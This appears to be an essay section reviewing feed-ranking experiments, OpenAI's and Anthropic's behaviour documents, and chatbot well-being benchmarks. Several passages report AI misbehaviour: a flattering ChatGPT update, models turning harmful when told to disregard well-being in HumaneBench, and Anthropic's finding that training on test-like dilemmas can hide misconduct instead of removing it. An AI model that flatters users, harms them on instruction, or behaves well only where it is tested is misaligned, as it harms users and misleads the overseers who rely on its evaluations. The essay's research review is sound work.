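A platform could instead ask people what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied how much difference this would make on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected, largely by predicting engagement, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

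The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the latest tweets, in standard deviations:

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

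If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet the algorithm selected was angrier than about 68% of the latest tweets. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. The algorithm therefore increased use while selecting political tweets that people wanted less.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and hostile than the algorithm's selection, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Giving people what they ask for respects their agency, but may also leave them with a more one-sided view of politics.

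The researchers reduced this problem with a small change, favouring the less hostile tweet when readers wanted two equally. This greatly reduced hostility without adding more content from the reader's own side. All these results come from a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of tweets to choose from might get different results.

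### Changing real feeds

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 desktop users got either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, another also moved down insults and outrage, and a third added news from 95 credible sources. The other two replaced political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes or were likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

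On average, the five alternatives had these effects:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hostility between supporters of the two parties | Down 0.027 standard deviations |
| Quality of users' experiences on the platforms | Down 0.038 standard deviations |
| Active time on Facebook | Down 22 seconds a day |
| Active time on Reddit | Down 12 seconds a day |
| Active time on X | Up 19 seconds a day |
| Well-being | No significant effect |

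The reduction in hostility is tiny, and it was one of ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one result being significant at the usual 5% level. But Piccardi and colleagues had found a slightly larger reduction on X in 2025, so chance is a less likely explanation. The extension also couldn't change what people saw on their phones, where most social media use takes place, so a platform might achieve more.

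On X, the average alternative feed increased time spent, while on Facebook time spent fell by 22 seconds a day. These results weaken the common excuse that a healthier feed would reduce use, although companies often have reason to fear that it will. Neither result shows what would happen to advertising revenue.

Ranking can also influence people's views. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) describe a seven-week experiment from 2023 in which they switched users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed. These users engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no political effect from turning the algorithm off.

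Even an improvement that seems safe can harm users. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension to hide toxic posts and comments in a six-week experiment with 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar share of non-toxic posts had no such effect, so a shorter feed alone does not explain the result.

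People in the filtered group also became lonelier. The harm was greater for those whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users than from influencers and organisations. The researchers suggest that by hiding toxic posts, the filter also kept people from seeing what others around them were arguing about.

This result supports IEEE 7010's approach of measuring well-being instead of assuming that a sensible change will improve it. Platforms may still have reason to remove some toxic posts, since hate speech can lead to violence against people who never see the feed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them.

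None of these three experiments shows that a company has adopted a better ranking. The researchers worked without the platforms' cooperation, so two of the teams had to use browser extensions.

### OpenAI's measures of success

In August 2025, a few months after it withdrew the flattering ChatGPT update, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for". It said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on better ways to measure long-term usefulness, but it cited no standard.

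OpenAI also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This is another proxy objective, and the figures don't distinguish someone who returns every morning for help with spreadsheets from someone who can no longer choose a dinner without advice. OpenAI hopes that satisfied users will subscribe for the long term, which gives it a reason to be useful but also to welcome dependence.

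In the statement, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would suggest a break during long sessions. OpenAI's illustration shows two buttons under the message, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and the company gives no figures on how many people stop after seeing it. For personal questions, such as whether to leave a boyfriend, ChatGPT would help people think the decision through instead of giving an answer. OpenAI also worked with more than 90 physicians on criteria for judging long conversations.

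### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. In an earlier version, announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI asked models to help users "make their own best decisions" without steering them towards an agenda.

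In March 2026 OpenAI explained further that, although its goal is to benefit humanity, it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. One reason it gives is respect for human autonomy, since a model that decided for itself which instructions served humanity could override the people using it. The arrangement protects users from a model pursuing its own goals, but a developer's instructions can still conflict with a user's interests.

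Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and to care about their long-term well-being. Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude's constitution with sharper focus on ethics and safety* quotes a passage that calls for attention to "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests".

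Suppose a man asks an AI assistant for the fifth time in one evening whether a mole on his arm looks dangerous. His immediate interest is reassurance, but his long-term interest may be to see a doctor or to stop checking. Answering again respects his request but may feed his anxiety, while refusing treats him as incapable of deciding for himself. The assistant could instead answer briefly and mention that he has asked several times, which would leave the decision to him.

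These documents affect the product more directly than most ethics guidelines. Anthropic uses its constitution to create training data and to rank the model's responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). The constitution's values so become part of what training rewards. But the values are the company's own. Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, and the title page lists its staff, several Claude models and external reviewers as contributors, but no standards body. OpenAI similarly presents the aims behind the Model Spec as its own.

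Both companies publish some evidence about how well their models follow these documents. OpenAI released a set of test prompts with the early 2025 version of the Model Spec. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution and promises to report where it falls short, for example in system cards, the testing reports that accompany its models. Outsiders can compare this material with the models' behaviour, though each company chooses most of what it tests and publishes.

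### Training a model on the reasons

Training a language model on an ethical document can change how it behaves, although reading the ACM code had no detectable effect on developers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a May 2026 study, Anthropic compared ways to prevent older Claude models from acting harmfully in fictional dilemmas.

Training on cases similar to those in a test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not in separate audits. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

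Training material less similar to the fictional dilemmas worked better. Anthropic trained models on documents about the constitution, stories about AIs behaving admirably, and conversations in which Claude advises someone with an ethical dilemma. All three improved behaviour in situations very different from the training, and the advice conversations reduced misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas to about zero. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough. The best methods taught Claude to explain why some actions are better than others, or gave it a fuller description of its character.

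These results suggest that a value document can affect how a model behaves, but they come from the company that wrote the document. They also concern misconduct in fictional dilemmas rather than whether users' lives improve, and a model that behaves well in those dilemmas may still flatter a lonely user.

### Benchmarks for well-being

Independent tests can show whether a company's model behaves as the company intends. In November 2025, a Silicon Valley group called Building Humane Technology released HumaneBench, which tests how well models protect users' well-being. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* describes 800 prompts on subjects such as body image, unhealthy attachment and relationship stress. Each of 15 models answered under three conditions: default settings, an instruction to prioritise humane principles, and an instruction to disregard users' well-being.

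The models behaved acceptably by default, but 10 of the 15 (67%) became harmful when told to disregard well-being. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still behaved acceptably under that instruction, according to the news site ForkLog. The default results matter most to people who use a developer's own chatbot. The results under the instruction to disregard well-being matter to anyone who uses another company's app, because that company can give the underlying model its own instructions, including instructions to keep people talking.

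Three AI models marked the answers: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first two are also among the four models that held up, and the other two of the four come from the same developers. This might be because the best models are also the best judges, but AI judges may also give higher marks to answers that resemble their own. No Google model is among the four, even though Gemini was a judge, which counts against simple favouritism. Still, all three judges could have given high marks for a warm tone rather than good advice.

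*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which covers more areas of life. Its 1,229 questions span seven areas, including relationships, health, finances, meaning, and faith. AI judges again do much of the marking. None of the 28 models in the first test scored above 72 out of 100.

The benchmark combines the areas with a geometric mean, which penalises a very low score more than an ordinary average does. For two areas with scores of 90 and 10:

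ordinary average = (90 + 10) ÷ 2 = 50

geometric mean = √(90 × 10) = 30

A model therefore can't easily make up for poor advice on relationships with excellent advice on money. But the method assumes a particular view of the good life. A model that says little about religion loses points for faith, even if an atheist user would prefer that.

Tests with longer conversations and human experts are more realistic. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on a suicide benchmark by the company Mpathic. Fifty licensed clinicians designed its 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness, and GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful responses. All the chatbots did less well on a separate benchmark about eating disorders, where they missed indirect signs. For instance, a user might present disordered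 eating as discipline or fitness, and a model that encourages the user's goals could make the problem worse.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* presents another project that uses multi-turn conversations. According to MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?*, researchers rather than developers run the tests, and anyone can trace a score back to its transcripts. Readers can therefore check an AI judge's decisions. However, a good transcript doesn't show that anyone's life improved, and researchers would have to follow the users to find that out.

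### Ethics washing and real costs

Critics accuse companies of "ethics washing" when they use ethical language to improve their image or avoid regulation without changing what they do. The charge is partly right about Facebook. Facebook did change its algorithm and accept a fall in time spent, and well-being influenced its choice of measure, but it also had a strong business reason for the change. When well-being later conflicted with that measure, Facebook refused a repair that might have reduced engagement.

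The changes at OpenAI are harder to judge. Sherwood News' *ChatGPT says maybe you should spend less time on ChatGPT* compares the break reminders to the "time well spent" movement, in which technology companies encouraged people to use their products less, even though those companies earned more from advertising when people stayed longer. A company that charges a flat subscription has to pay for the computing behind every message, so a shorter conversation can save it money. Break reminders are therefore weak evidence that a company is giving up profit, at least for paying users, though they would be stronger evidence in a chatbot that depends on advertising.

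OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 update is better evidence, because the update had done well with users in trials. OpenAI also helped publish research that linked heavy use of ChatGPT with loneliness and dependence. In *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, Platformer credits OpenAI for this openness and wishes companies like Meta would do the same. Publishing unwelcome findings is risky because regulators and lawyers can quote them. But OpenAI withdrew the update after a visible failure, and neither the withdrawal nor the published research shows that a standard influenced the company.

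Anthropic's constitution has drawn a milder form of the criticism. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany welcomes the document's publication as a step in the right direction, but notes that the company might have prepared it in response to looming regulation. Even so, if the prospect of a law leads a company to publish its aims and train its models on them, outside pressure has changed its conduct, though no standards body can take credit for the change.

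A clearer sign of commitment would be a company giving up a popular and profitable feature because its own measurements showed that users were worse off. Outsiders would also need to know how much weight well-being has in training. They learned the points in Facebook's formula only through leaked documents. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the values they want their models to have, but not the weight each reward signal receives, so outsiders can't tell how much user approval is traded for users' long-term good in training.
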